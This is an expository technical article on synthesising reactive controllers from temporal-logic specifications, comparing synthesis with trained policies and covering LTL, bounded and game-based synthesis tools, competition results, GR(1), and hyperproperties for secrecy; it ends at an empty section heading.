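# Synthesising controllers from specifications instead of training them, and explaining them by how they were derived

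## Reactive synthesis and trained policies: the basic ideas

Reactive synthesis automatically constructs a controller from a logical description of what the controller must do. An engineer writes the description, or specification, and a synthesis tool either returns a controller that satisfies it for every possible sequence of inputs or reports that no such controller exists. The logician Alonzo Church posed the problem in 1957. Finkbeiner, in *Synthesis of Reactive Systems*, lists circuits, device drivers, robots and manufacturing plants among the later applications.

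Machine learning produces controllers differently. Developers train a neural network on data or by reward, test it or try to verify it, and deploy it if the results are good enough. The trained network is called a trained policy. Synthesis and training both produce a machine that turns inputs into outputs, but the reasons to trust it differ. Stating this difference exactly requires a few definitions.

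### Reactive systems, traces and temporal logic

A reactive system reads inputs and produces outputs without end. Hardware circuits and communication protocols are standard examples; Bloem (2020), in *Synthesis*, adds mobile phones, operating systems and PowerPoint. A program that computes a square root is not reactive, since it takes one number, returns another and stops. Its correctness is a relation between one input and one output. A reactive system never delivers a final answer, so its correctness depends on the whole history of its behaviour.

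The usual teaching example is an arbiter, a circuit that controls access to a shared resource such as a communication bus. In the smallest version, the arbiter has one input, a request signal r from a single client, and one output, a grant signal g. At each step, each signal is on or off. A trace is the infinite sequence of inputs and outputs in one run, such as request, grant, nothing, request, grant, and so on.

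A specification defines which traces are allowed. Researchers in reactive synthesis usually write it in linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 for reasoning about programs. LTL adds a few temporal operators to the ordinary "and", "or", "not" and "if".

| Operator | Written | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Next | X φ | φ holds one step from now |
| Eventually | F φ | φ holds now or at some later step |
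| Always | G φ | φ holds now and at every later step |
| Until | φ U ψ | ψ holds now or at some later step, and φ holds at every step before that |
| Weak until | φ W ψ | as "until", except that ψ may never come if φ holds forever |

Of LTL's temporal operators, only "next" and "until" are basic. "Eventually φ" (F φ) abbreviates "true until φ", and "always φ" (G φ) abbreviates "not eventually not φ". The requirement that every request is eventually granted is then written G(r → F g), which means that at every step, if there is a request, there is a grant at that step or later. The formula sets no deadline, so an arbiter that takes a million steps to grant each request satisfies it. An LTL formula is evaluated on one trace at a time. Properties that compare several traces, such as the absence of information leaks, are called hyperproperties and need a richer logic.

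### Controllers

In the most general sense, a controller is a function from the inputs received so far to the current output. Walukiewicz, in *Synthesis with finite automata*, notes that this definition covers every physical device that bases its answers on the history of inputs, and excludes any device with an oracle or look-ahead.

A practical controller has finite memory and usually takes the form of a Mealy machine. Finkbeiner and Klein (2018), in *Reactive Synthesis*, define a Mealy machine as a finite set of states S with an initial state, a transition function that maps the current state and input to the next state, and an output function that maps the same pair to the current output. In a Moore machine, the output depends only on the state, so an input can affect the outputs only from the next step on. For example, a one-state Mealy machine can grant in exactly the steps when a request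 arrives, by copying the request r to the grant g, but no Moore machine can do this because it sets the grant before reading the request.

Bloem gives a two-state controller for G(r → F g). In state q0, the controller does not grant. It moves to q1 if there is a request and otherwise stays in q0. In q1, it grants and returns to q0, whatever the input. Its output depends only on the state, so it is a Moore machine.

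### Checking a finished controller

Model checking determines whether every trace of a given controller satisfies a formula. In the standard method, as Finkbeiner and Klein describe it, the model checker negates the formula and translates the negation into a Büchi automaton, a finite machine that reads infinite traces and accepts a trace if some run on it passes through a marked state infinitely often. This automaton accepts exactly the traces that violate the original formula. The model checker then combines it with the controller into one finite graph, whose nodes each pair a controller state with an automaton state, and looks for an infinite path that keeps returning to a marked state. Any such path yields a counterexample, a trace of the controller that violates the formula. If no such path exists, all of the controller's infinitely many traces satisfy the formula.

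For G(r → F g), the bad traces contain a request with no grant at that step or any later one. An automaton with two states can recognise them. It may stay in the first state for any number of steps. On a step with a request and no grant, it may move to the second, marked state, where it can remain only while the grant stays off. When the automaton is combined with Bloem's controller, a request in q0 lets it enter the marked state, but the controller moves to q1 and grants at the next step, leaving the automaton with no move. A request in q1 is granted in the same step, so it does not let the automaton enter the marked state. There is therefore no bad path, and the controller is correct. If the controller never grants, the search immediately finds a counterexample in which a single request is never granted.

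### Synthesis as a game

The standard approach to synthesis treats the search for a controller as a game between two players, the controller and the environment. At each step the environment sets the inputs and then the controller sets the outputs (for Moore machines the order is reversed), and the play goes on forever. The controller wins if the resulting trace satisfies the specification, and the environment wins otherwise.

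A strategy is a rule that picks a player's next move from the moves so far. A controller is therefore a strategy, and a correct controller is a winning strategy because it satisfies the specification for every sequence of inputs. A specification is realizable if at least one controller satisfies it. Bloem describes verification, by comparison, as having only one player, because a finished controller has no choices left to make. Synthesis treats the environment as an opponent that chooses inputs freely. Real clients do not try to make the arbiter fail, but a strategy that beats such an opponent also works for every client.

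The specification G(r → F g) is realizable. The simplest winning strategy is to grant always, which needs only one state and no inputs, and gives every request its grant in the same step. Bloem's two-state controller also satisfies the specification.

The always-granting controller is correct but probably not what anyone had in mind. It is a mild example of the "strange" solutions that Walukiewicz warns are very likely when a specification is not accurate enough. An engineer can rule it out by adding a clause. Dimitrova (2025), in *Synthesis of Infinite-State Reactive Systems (Part 1)*, gives a "no spurious grants" requirement, which forbids a grant before the first request and a second grant with no new request since the last. This clause rules out the always-granting controller but not Bloem's. Adding a second client and banning simultaneous grants would also rule it out, but Finkbeiner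 notes that a very simple solution to the two-client problem ignores the requests altogether and grants to each client in turn. The difference between what a specification requires and what the people who wrote it wanted is the specification gap, and proving that a controller satisfies the specification cannot close it.

The second example is G(g ↔ X r), which means grant now exactly if a request comes at the next step. Some traces satisfy it, such as the one with no requests and no grants, or the one with both at every step. Every input sequence even has a matching output sequence, obtained by moving each request one step earlier. But no controller satisfies the formula, because it would need to know the next input in advance. If it grants at the first step, the environment can violate the formula by sending no request at the second, and if it does not grant, the environment can do so by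 sending one. Bloem therefore calls the specification "clairvoyant".

Realizability is a stronger requirement than satisfiability, which requires only one good trace. It is also stronger than requiring a good output sequence for every input sequence, because, as Walukiewicz stresses, the controller must produce its output "on-line", one step at a time. Reversing the formula removes the difficulty. *SemML* (2025), which describes a synthesis tool of the same name, uses G(r ↔ X g) as its introductory example. This formula requires a grant at the next step exactly if there is a request now, so the controller needs only one bit of memory, for the last request. Realizability therefore depends on who controls which signal. If the environment set g and the controller set r, the reversed formula would again require the controller to know the next input in advance.

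An environment can also win without any single step at which the controller has plainly lost. Walukiewicz considers a device that reads and writes bits. The rule is that if the environment sends 1 infinitely often, the device may write 1 only finitely often; otherwise, it must write 1 infinitely often. The environment can win by sending 0s until the device writes a 1, then sending a single 1, and repeating the process. If the device keeps writing 1s, both sides produce infinitely many, which breaks the rule. If the device eventually stops, the environment sends only finitely many 1s, so the device should have written infinitely many.

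Engineers often encounter unrealizable specifications, and the reason is often a missing assumption about the environment. In *Synthesis of Designs from Property Specifications*, Pnueli (2006) works through a two-client arbiter that may withdraw a grant only after the client has dropped its request. The synthesis algorithm finds the specification unrealizable because one client could hold the resource forever and starve the other. Adding the assumption that clients eventually release the resource fixes this. *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (2019) describes a similar arbiter with an extra input that forbids all grants while it is off. The environment can leave that input off forever, so that no client ever receives a grant. Each added assumption makes the controller's task easier but its guarantee narrower, because the guarantee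 applies only if the environment satisfies the assumption.

### From Church to Pnueli and Rosner

Church stated the synthesis problem at a summer institute on symbolic logic at Cornell University in 1957. Given a requirement in a suitable logic, the task is to find a representation of a circuit that satisfies it, "or alternatively, to determine that there is no such circuit" (Church, quoted in Thomas 2008, *Optimizing Winning Strategies in Regular Infinite Games*). Church did not explicitly restrict the problem to machines with finite memory. According to *Synthesis of Infinite State Systems* (2025), researchers added this restriction only after the first solution.

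J. Richard Büchi and Lawrence Landweber gave that solution in 1969. They took specifications in monadic second-order logic, which quantifies over points in time and sets of such points, and turned each one into an infinite game on a finite graph. They proved that exactly one of the two players has a winning strategy, that an algorithm can determine which, and that the winner needs only finite memory. A realizable specification in this logic therefore always has a finite-state controller. When a specification is unrealizable, the algorithm can produce the environment's winning strategy, which shows the engineer how every controller fails. In the same year, Michael Rabin solved the problem using automata on infinite trees.

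None of this was usable at the time, because translating logic into automata took far too much computation. Pnueli's temporal logic offered a language that needed less. Around 1981 Pierre Wolper and E. Allen Emerson, each using his own version of temporal logic, considered synthesis from temporal formulas, and both concluded that a specification is realizable whenever it is satisfiable. Pnueli later remarked that this holds only if the environment cooperates fully, and the clairvoyant arbiter shows what goes wrong when it does not. Pnueli and Roni Rosner gave the problem its modern formulation in 1989. *Finite LTL Synthesis is EXPTIME-complete* (2016) credits them with treating LTL synthesis as a two-player game and with establishing its worst-case complexity, which is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. According to Pnueli, the complexity result discouraged research on the subject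 for a long time.

### What each route must trust

In the synthesis approach, engineers specify the behaviour they want, synthesise a controller and deploy it. The controller is guaranteed to meet the specification because the tool extracts it from a winning strategy, which by definition satisfies the specification on every input sequence. This is why such controllers are called "correct by construction". Pnueli opened his talk by asking why anyone should verify a program when a tool can synthesise a correct one. Piterman (2022), in *Reactive Synthesis*, asks much the same question of engineers who rely on extensive testing and verification.

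The guarantee holds only if the specification captures what its writers wanted, the real environment keeps to the assumptions, and the synthesis tool has no bug. The third condition is the easiest to relax, since a separate model checker can examine the finished controller, usually with much less computation than synthesis, but the other two remain. The reactive systems group at CISPA, a German research centre for information security, describes synthesis as shifting the burden of writing a correct implementation from the engineer to the algorithm, leaving the engineer responsible for the correctness of the specification. The tool gives some help with this by exposing contradictory requirements before anyone has built anything, and Dimitrova counts this early debugging of specifications among the main benefits of synthesis.

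The other route is to train a controller, test or verify it, and then deploy it. Training alone guarantees nothing about inputs outside the training experience, so any guarantee comes from the testing or verification.

Testing covers only a sample of the possible input sequences. With one request signal there are more than a billion different sequences of thirty steps, and with two signals there are as many of fifteen steps. For some properties, even testing every sequence of a fixed length would not be enough. If a request is still waiting when the test ends, the grant might come one step later, so a tester who cannot look inside the controller can never refute G(r → F g).

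Verification of a trained policy can cover all inputs within stated bounds, but then it needs a specification and usually a model of the environment, just as synthesis does. If it finds a counterexample, the developers must also retrain or patch the policy and verify it again. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, still regard the lack of rigorous guarantees as a major barrier to deploying neural policies in safety-critical domains. "Verified" can mean rather different things for two trained policies, because verification methods differ. The survey sorts them by whether they are formal or probabilistic, whether they check single steps or behaviour over several steps, and how strong a guarantee they give.

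| What must be right | Synthesis | Training, then testing | Training, then formal verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Yes, all of it | Only the pass criteria of the tests | Yes, for the verified properties |
| Environment model | Yes | Test scenarios take its place | Yes, for behaviour over several steps |
| Tool | Synthesis tool, or a model checker run on its output | Simulator and test software | Verifier |
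| Training data or reward | Not used | Yes | Affects whether the policy passes, not whether the proof holds |
| Test coverage | Not needed for the guarantee | Yes | Not needed for the verified properties |

On this comparison, synthesis looks better than training wherever it is available, but often it is not. Dimitrova's example requirements, that a vehicle should eventually reach its next waypoint and never collide with an obstacle, can each be written in one line of LTL, but nobody has a comparable formula for which patterns of pixels show a pedestrian. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that learned policies may drift from the designer's intent, whereas synthesis needs an explicit, finite model of the environment and an exhaustive exploration of large state spaces, which makes it impractical in the open-ended domains where learning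 does best.

For this reason, some approaches combine learning with formal methods. An engineer can synthesise only a shield, a small component that replaces a policy's unsafe actions at run time. In Bloem's description, people or machine learning provide excellent average behaviour, and formal methods provide an acceptable worst case. More recently, researchers have had large language models write controllers that a model checker then accepts or rejects, as in *Natural Synthesis* (2026). The first open question is when synthesis, alone or combined with learning, can replace training followed by checking.

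A specification usually has many correct controllers, and a synthesis tool returns one of them. Finkbeiner and Klein show three controllers for a two-client arbiter that all satisfy the same formula: one grants only on request, a smaller one keeps granting to the same client until the other asks, and a third, produced by the classic game-based algorithm, is much larger than necessary. An engineer cannot learn from the proof of correctness which of them is on the chip, why it grants to the second client at a given moment, or whether its behaviour reveals a missing clause in the specification. A controller is legible if a person can predict its behaviour, give reasons for its actions and notice what is wrong with it. One proposal for making synthesised controllers legible is to show people the derivation history, which is the ordered series of intermediate controllers with the reason for each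 change. Only studies with human subjects can settle whether people understand a controller better after seeing how it was derived.

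## From a temporal specification to a circuit: synthesising a bus arbiter

### Two properties, two states

An arbiter for two clients has two request inputs, r0 and r1, and two grant outputs, g0 and g1. Two properties are enough to show how synthesis works. Mutual exclusion, G ¬(g0 ∧ g1), means the arbiter never grants to both clients at once. Fairness, G(r0 → F g0) ∧ G(r1 → F g1), means every request eventually gets a grant.

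Bounded synthesis, which Sven Schewe and Bernd Finkbeiner introduced in 2007, looks for a controller with at most a given number of states. The search starts at one state and raises the bound until it finds a controller.

A Moore machine with one state always produces the same output, and all four possible outputs fail. If the machine grants to nobody, or to only one client, some client can request and wait forever. If it grants to both, it violates mutual exclusion. A one-state Mealy machine fails too, although its output can depend on the current requests. When both clients request at every step, its output never changes, and the same four cases apply.

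A controller with two states is enough to arbitrate between two clients. It grants to client 0 in state t0 and to client 1 in state t1, and it changes state at every step whatever the inputs. It therefore never grants to both clients at once, and no client waits more than one step. *Explainable Reactive Synthesis* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and Torfah, 2020) uses this round-robin controller as the starting point for a larger example.

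Trying every machine to find such a controller is practical only when the bound on the number of states is tiny. For this arbiter, there are 4 Moore machines with one state, 4,096 with two and about 34 million with three. Synthesis tools therefore describe the required controller as a set of logical constraints and use a solver to search for it. This requires a finite certificate that a controller satisfies a formula about infinite traces.

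### The automaton, the run graph and the annotation

The certificate starts from the model checker's automaton for bad traces, but uses it to define good ones. A trace is good if every run on it visits marked states only finitely often. Under this reading, the automaton is a universal co-Büchi automaton. *The Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP)* (Jacobs, Pérez and colleagues, 2022) defines "universal" to mean that every run must meet the condition, and "co-Büchi" to mean that a run may visit the marked states, now called rejecting states, only finitely often.

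Four automaton states are enough for the two-property arbiter. A run can always stay in the initial state q. If client 0 requests and gets no grant in the same step, another run branches off to w0, where client 0 is waiting. This run stays there while g0 is off and ends when g0 comes on. State w1 does the same for client 1. If both grants are on together, a run branches off to an error state and never leaves it. The two waiting states and the error state are rejecting.

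Each node of the run graph pairs a controller state with a state of this automaton, and the graph contains only the pairs that some input sequence can reach. The round-robin controller's run graph has four nodes.

| Node | Situation | Next nodes | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| (t0, q) | Client 0 has the grant | (t1, q), and also (t1, w1) if client 1 requests | 0 |
| (t1, q) | Client 1 has the grant | (t0, q), and also (t0, w0) if client 0 requests | 0 |
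| (t1, w1) | Client 1 was waiting and gets its grant | None | 1 |
| (t0, w0) | Client 0 was waiting and gets its grant | None | 1 |

The last column is the annotation, which gives every node a natural number that never falls along an edge and rises along every edge into a rejecting state. If the graph had a loop through a rejecting state, the number at that state would have to be greater than itself, so no annotation could exist. If there is no such loop, numbering each node by the largest number of rejecting states on any path to it gives a valid annotation. An annotation therefore exists exactly when the controller is correct. In this example, the 1 in the table also means that no request waits longer than one step.

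The one-state controller that always grants to client 0 has no valid certificate. Once client 1 has requested, the node for "client 1 is waiting" leads back to itself because g1 never comes on, so the node's number would have to be greater than itself.

In bounded synthesis, the solver has to find both the controller and its annotation. It chooses an output for each state, a next state for each combination of state and input, and a number for each node, so that all the rules hold. If no choice works, the tool raises the bound. BoSy, a tool that Peter Faymonville, Finkbeiner and Leander Tentrup developed at Saarland University, translates these constraints into Boolean formulas, with or without quantifiers, and passes them to existing solvers. Since an unrealizable specification has no controller of any size, BoSy also looks for a winning strategy for the environment. Other versions add constraints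 gradually. The solver proposes a controller, and the tool checks it for errors and adds only the constraints that rule out the errors it finds.

### What the two properties leave open

Of the 4,096 two-state machines, 32 satisfy both properties. In each of them, one state grants the bus to client 0 and the other grants it to client 1. The machine must change state when the client without the grant makes a request, and otherwise it may change or stay. The solver returns one of the 32, and nothing in the specification favours round robin over the others.

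All 32 lack an idle state, so they grant the bus to some client at every step, even when nobody has requested it. If only client 0 ever requests the bus, the round-robin controller still gives half of all steps to client 1. This is a simple case of the specification gap, and the annotation does not reveal it. Baumeister and colleagues close the gap with a third property, which forbids unrequested grants, and repair the round-robin controller until it satisfies all three. They attribute the problem to declarative specifications, which leave the synthesis process free to settle any unspecified behaviour arbitrarily.

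Bounding the number of states does not remove this freedom, and it can lead to a controller the engineer does not want, because the smallest controller is often the one that ignores the most inputs.

### The game-based route in ltlsynt

The other main approach is to build the game between controller and environment explicitly. The tool ltlsynt, part of the Spot library from the French engineering school EPITA, does this. In *Dissecting ltlsynt*, Renkin, Schlehuber-Caissier and colleagues explain the steps with a smaller formula than the arbiter's, a ↔ F x, which requires the output x to be on at some step if and only if the input a is on at the first step.

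First, ltlsynt translates the formula into a deterministic parity automaton. Each transition may carry a number, called its colour, and the automaton accepts a trace if the largest colour that keeps recurring is odd. In a deterministic automaton, each trace has at most one run. The automaton for the arbiter above had several runs at once, which is fine for an annotation, but the players in a game need to know their current position. In the example, if a is on at the first step, the transitions have colour 0 until x comes on and colour 1 from then on. If a is off at the first step, the transitions have colour 1 as long as x stays off, and no transition allows x to come on.

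Next, the tool splits every transition into two moves, with the environment picking the value of a and then the controller picking the value of x. This gives a parity game, which ltlsynt solves with Wiesław Zielonka's recursive algorithm. One of the two players always has a winning strategy that depends only on the current position. Here the controller wins. If a is on at the first step, the controller turns x on at once and can do anything afterwards. Otherwise it keeps x off forever.

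This strategy is already a Mealy machine with three states, one of which leaves the output open. ltlsynt uses that freedom to merge states, reducing the machine to two. The reduced machine copies a to x until a first goes off, and keeps x off from then on. The tool then encodes the machine as a circuit of AND gates, inverters and latches, where a latch stores one bit until the next step. One latch and one AND gate are enough for this example.

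The reduction makes the controller smaller but also makes it react to later values of a, although the specification depends only on the first. If a stays on for ten steps and then goes off, x goes off with it. The specification alone can't explain this reaction. It comes from the merging step, where an arbitrary output happened to make two states equal.

Larger circuits soon become unreadable. The manual page for Spot's *ltlsynt* works through a formula with two inputs and one output. The controller has only three states, but the circuit has two latches and 14 AND gates, written in a numerical file format that the page describes as "not very human friendly". The tool can draw the circuit instead. It also has an option to check the result against the negated specification, to guard against errors in the earlier steps.

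ltlsynt also tries to avoid building one large game. It can split a specification into parts that constrain different outputs, solve each part separately and combine the results. This would work for the fairness property alone, since each half concerns one grant signal, but mutual exclusion ties g0 to g1 and the arbiter has to stay whole. For some classes of formulas the tool bypasses the game and constructs a machine directly.

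### Worst-case cost and actual performance

Pnueli and Rosner showed that synthesis from LTL is 2EXPTIME-complete. An algorithm can solve every instance in time that is doubly exponential in the formula's length n, or roughly 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, which is 256 for n = 3, 65,536 for n = 4, and more than four billion for n = 5. No algorithm can do fundamentally better on all instances, because every other problem solvable within such a limit can be translated efficiently into LTL synthesis.

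In the game-based route, most of the computation goes into constructing the automaton. Jacobs and colleagues point out that constructing a nondeterministic Büchi automaton from a formula takes exponential time, and constructing a deterministic parity automaton takes doubly exponential time. Bounded synthesis does not need the deterministic automaton, but it still takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, because the smallest correct controller for some formulas has doubly exponentially many states.

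The lower bound is unconditional. It relies on a theorem that computers can solve strictly more problems when given enough extra time. It does not depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a much easier logic problem.

However, a worst-case bound does not determine how long a tool takes on a given specification. The best evidence on actual running times comes from SYNTCOMP, an annual competition founded in 2014. Its organisers run every tool on a shared library of benchmarks and rank the tools by the number they solve. They check the synthesised controllers with a model checker and disqualify any tool that produces a wrong result. If a controller is too large to check, they assume it is correct, but this had happened only a handful of times by 2021.

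The 2025 LTL synthesis track had 1,586 specifications, and each tool had 60 minutes and 160 GB of memory per specification. According to *Natural Synthesis*, ltlsynt won by solving 1,297, or 82%, and SemML came second with 1,295. The programme of SYNT (2026), the workshop that accompanies the competition, scheduled the 2026 results for 25 July.

The ranking of the two leading tools in the 2025 competition reveals little about their methods. *SemML 2.0*, by SemML's developers Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Prokop (2026), attributes ltlsynt's win to new benchmarks that triggered an easily fixed crash in SemML. The developers reran the competition's benchmarks on their new version, two earlier winners and the old SemML, allowing 30 minutes for each of 1,585 instances.

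| Tool | Solved at SYNTCOMP 2025 | Realizability decided in the rerun | Circuits task solved in the rerun | Circuit quality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemML 2.0 | Did not exist | 1,412 | 1,375 | 1.82 |
| Strix | Did not take part | 1,346 | 1,330 | 1.85 |
| SemML, earlier version | 1,295 | 1,361 | 1,273 | 1.38 |
| ltlsynt | 1,297 | 1,319 | 1,213 | 1.28 |

The quality score compares each circuit with the smallest one that any of the four tools produced. A circuit of that size scores 2, and one ten times as large scores 1. On average, Strix and SemML 2.0 are therefore close to the best known sizes, while ltlsynt's circuits are about five times as large. The averages are not quite comparable, since each covers only the instances its tool solved. Size also trades off against coverage. When the developers switched off SemML's most computationally demanding reductions, it solved 1,392 instances,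 but its score fell to 1.59.

All the tools solved 924 of the instances in under ten seconds, while 128 others remained unsolved by every tool after half an hour. So for more than half of this library, the doubly exponential bound has no visible effect. But researchers collected the benchmarks, and many belong to families whose members differ only in a parameter such as the number of clients. The high share of solved instances therefore does not show how often synthesis would work on a new specification written by an engineer.

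SemML is fast partly because it uses machine learning to choose which parts of the game to explore first, instead of building the whole automaton up front. Each automaton state is labelled with LTL formulas that describe what remains to be satisfied from that point on, and a learned model uses these labels to predict which moves are winning. A wrong prediction wastes time but cannot produce a wrong controller, because the game solver still has to find a winning strategy. Křetínský and colleagues suggest that the same labels, which stay attached to the controller's states, could one day be used to provide explanations while it runs.

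Language models that write circuits for a model checker to verify have since solved more of the 2025 benchmarks than either leading tool. Industry has so far made little use of synthesis. Jacobs and colleagues contrast it with model checking, which companies do use. *Natural Synthesis* attributes the limited adoption of synthesis largely to its reputation for high complexity and to the lack of tools that scale to industrial systems.

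### Integers and other infinite state spaces

If an arbiter counts how long each client has waited and the counts have no upper limit, the system has infinitely many states. Synthesis is then undecidable in general, so no algorithm can always stop with the right answer for every specification. Tools can still solve many individual cases.

The tool *sweap* (Azzopardi, Di Stefano and Piterman, 2026) reduces such problems to finite ones. It replaces the integers with a finite list of facts about them, such as whether x is at most 4, and passes the resulting LTL problem to Strix or SemML. If the finite problem has a controller, it also solves the original problem. If the environment wins, sweap checks whether the environment's strategy is possible with actual integers. If not, sweap adds facts that rule out the strategy and tries again.

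This loop alone often fails on "eventually" properties. If a controller keeps adding 1 to x, then x eventually passes any limit, but no finite number of simple refinements can establish this. sweap therefore adds the assumption that a value which keeps rising, without similar decreases, must reach the next interval. It also stores facts compactly. For example, x ≤ 0, x ≤ 4 and x ≤ 10 divide the number line into four intervals, so two bits are enough to record which one x is in.

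Proving that no controller exists can be harder than finding one. In one of the paper's examples, the controller must keep x below 10. It can move x up and down by 1, but it must eventually enter a second phase, in which the environment may add any integer to x. No controller can do this, because the environment can always add at least 10. But in sweap's usual setting the environment has to keep track of x exactly during the first phase, which no finite list of facts can do. The 2026 version can instead give the controller control of these facts. The environment then has a finite winning strategy, which is to wait for the second phase and add 10.

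Issy, a tool from 2025, instead analyses the infinite game itself in symbolic form and computes the set of positions from which a player can win. To avoid an endless series of small steps, it looks for arguments that cover arbitrarily many steps at once. Azzopardi and colleagues report that sweap outperforms the main competing tool on benchmarks from the literature. Neither approach can guarantee an answer.

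### The AMBA arbiter and GR(1)

Engineers can also make synthesis cheaper by restricting the logic. In the fragment GR(1), short for "generalised reactivity of rank 1", a specification has assumptions about the environment and guarantees by the controller. Both may contain initial conditions, rules about the current and the next step, and conditions that must hold infinitely often. The infinitely-often part has the form

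(GF a₁ ∧ … ∧ GF aₘ) → (GF b₁ ∧ … ∧ GF bₙ)

where GF a means that a holds again and again without end. If all the assumptions recur, all the guarantees must recur too.

The two-client arbiter fits this form with one extra bit per client, which records whether a request is still waiting. Fairness then requires each of these bits to be off infinitely often. With two requests, two grants and two waiting bits, the game has at most 2⁶ = 64 positions. A GR(1) solver runs in time polynomial in the number of positions, so its running time is exponential in the number of signals but not doubly exponential. The controller it extracts works towards b₁, then b₂, and so on to bₙ before starting again, so it has to store which guarantee is next.

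In 2007 Roderick Bloem and colleagues used this method on an industrial design, the arbiter for the AHB bus in ARM's AMBA standard. Up to 16 devices, called masters, can start transfers on this bus. The arbiter decides which master goes next, but it must also respect bursts, which are transfers of several pieces of data in a row, and locks, which stop other masters from interrupting. The specification includes the assumption that the bus is ready for a new transfer infinitely often, and the guarantee that a master that keeps requesting the bus eventually gets it.

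The synthesis worked, showing that the method could handle a protocol that chip designers use. But with many masters, the synthesised arbiter was much larger than a hand-written one, and each further master added far more to its size. A designer reuses one regular structure for all masters, whereas a synthesis tool starts from a description of all winning moves, and nothing in particular leads it to that structure.

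Part of the excess came from the specification rather than the tool. *Synthesis of AMBA AHB from formal specification* found that the first specification lacked important assumptions. Adding them reduced synthesis time and the number of gates by about an order of magnitude. The likely reason is that the first arbiter had to handle environment behaviour that the protocol never allows. A correctness check would not have revealed this, since the larger circuit also satisfied its specification.

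### Controllers that break their own assumptions

Missing assumptions waste time and gates. Badly chosen assumptions can be worse, because the formula "if the assumptions hold, then the guarantees hold" is true whenever the assumptions are false. A controller that can make an assumption false can therefore satisfy the formula without meeting the guarantees.

Suppose an engineer adds two assumptions to the specification of a single-client arbiter whose guarantee is G(r → F g). The first is that a client that requests and gets no grant keeps requesting at the next step, G((r ∧ ¬g) → X r). The second is that the client is infinitely often not requesting, GF ¬r. Each assumption describes a well-behaved client, but together they allow a controller that never grants anything to satisfy the whole specification. If the client never requests, the guarantee holds trivially. If it does request, the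 first assumption forces it to keep requesting forever, which contradicts the second. One of the assumptions is therefore false on that trace, so the implication from the assumptions to the guarantee is true.

A synthesis tool may well return this controller, since it has one state and no gates, and a model checker will accept it because it satisfies the formula. The round-robin controller made unrequested grants because the specification was missing a clause. Here the specification states the guarantee in full, but the client still gets no grants.

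One can detect the problem before synthesis by treating the assumptions as a game of their own and checking whether the environment can still satisfy them from every position the play can reach, whatever the controller does from there. Specifications that pass this test are called well-separated. The two assumptions above fail it. A client can satisfy both by never requesting, but once it has made a request without getting a grant, it can no longer satisfy both if the controller never grants.

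To fix this, the engineer can assume less about a client that is still waiting, replacing GF ¬r with G((r ∧ g) → F ¬r), so that only a client holding the grant must eventually drop its request. The controller cannot make this assumption false by withholding grants, so the never-granting controller no longer satisfies the specification. If a client requests forever and never receives a grant, both assumptions hold but the guarantee fails.

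## Controllers that must not leak secrets: synthesis from hyperproperties

### A leak in two traces

A controller satisfies an LTL formula if each of its traces satisfies it individually. Secrecy cannot be checked one trace at a time, because detecting a leak requires comparing two traces.

Take a controller that reads one secret bit s at each step and sets one public output o. An attacker sees o but not s. If the controller copies s to o, its traces include these two:

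| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Every later step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace A, secret s | on | off | off |
| Trace A, output o | on | off | off |
| Trace B, secret s | off | off | off |
| Trace B, output o | off | off | off |

An attacker who sees o turn on at the first step knows that s was on. Yet each trace could also come from a controller that leaks nothing. One such controller turns o on only at the first step, whatever s does. It produces trace A when s is on only at the first step. Another never turns o on and produces trace B when s stays off.

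The argument extends to every LTL formula. A formula that rejects the copying controller must be false on at least one of that controller's traces. A second controller could produce that trace's outputs regardless of s. It leaks nothing, but it can also produce that trace, so the formula rejects it too. An engineer can block the leak in LTL, for example with G ¬o, but only by also ruling out harmless controllers.

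### Hyperproperties and HyperLTL

A hyperproperty is a property that relates several traces. Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider coined the term in 2008. A trace property is a set of traces, and a system satisfies it if all its traces belong to the set. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, and a system satisfies it if the set of all its traces is one of those sets. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, notes that researchers had studied particular hyperproperties long before the term existed, such as noninterference in computer security and robustness in engineering.

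HyperLTL, introduced in 2014, adds quantifiers over traces to LTL. A formula is a list of quantifiers, each either "for all traces" (∀) or "there is a trace" (∃), followed by an LTL formula in which every signal is labelled with the number of its trace. For example, o₁ is the output on trace π₁. *Logics for Context-free Hyperproperties* (2026) still ranks HyperLTL as the most important logic for hyperproperties.

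Observational determinism is the standard example. Any two traces with equal public inputs must have equal public outputs:

∀π₁ ∀π₂. G(I₁ = I₂) → G(O₁ = O₂)

Here I stands for all public inputs and O for all public outputs. The copying controller has no public inputs, so any two of its traces agree on them, but traces A and B differ in o. The controller therefore violates the formula, and A and B together are the counterexample. Both harmless controllers satisfy the formula.

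The same formula can express fairness. CISPA gives the example of a hiring system in which any two applicants who differ only in sensitive attributes must get the same decision. I then stands for everything the system may use, and O for the decision. The guarantee depends on which attributes the engineer lists as sensitive. If postcode is not listed, the system may use it, even where it reveals ethnicity almost perfectly.

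A model checker can verify such a formula by self-composition. It runs two copies of the controller side by side, each with its own inputs, and treats the pair as a single system. A statement about two traces of the controller then becomes an ordinary LTL statement about one trace of the pair. Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues note in *Verifying Hyperliveness* (2020) that checking formulas with only "for all" quantifiers has the same complexity as checking LTL, although a controller with n states can produce a pair with up to n² states.

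### A synthesised controller that leaks

If a specification does not require secrecy, the synthesised controller may leak secrets. *Synthesizing Reactive Systems from Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues, 2019) demonstrates this with a system that must keep decisions secret until it may publish them. Its inputs indicate that someone has made a decision, what the decision was, and whether publication is allowed. An internal output stores the last decision, and a public output, "result", announces it.

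They first gave the LTL tool BoSy only the functional requirements. In the controller it returned, the public result changed with every decision, published or not. They then added a hyperproperty:

∀π₁ ∀π₂. (publish₁ ∨ publish₂) R (result₁ ↔ result₂)

The operator R ("release") requires its right-hand side to hold up to and including the first step at which its left-hand side holds, or forever if the left-hand side never holds. Two traces must therefore show the same result until one of them publishes. The new controller still records each decision but reveals it only after a publish command.

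However, the formula requires nothing after the first publication on either trace, so a controller that keeps the first decision secret and leaks all later ones also satisfies it.

### Which formulas an algorithm can decide

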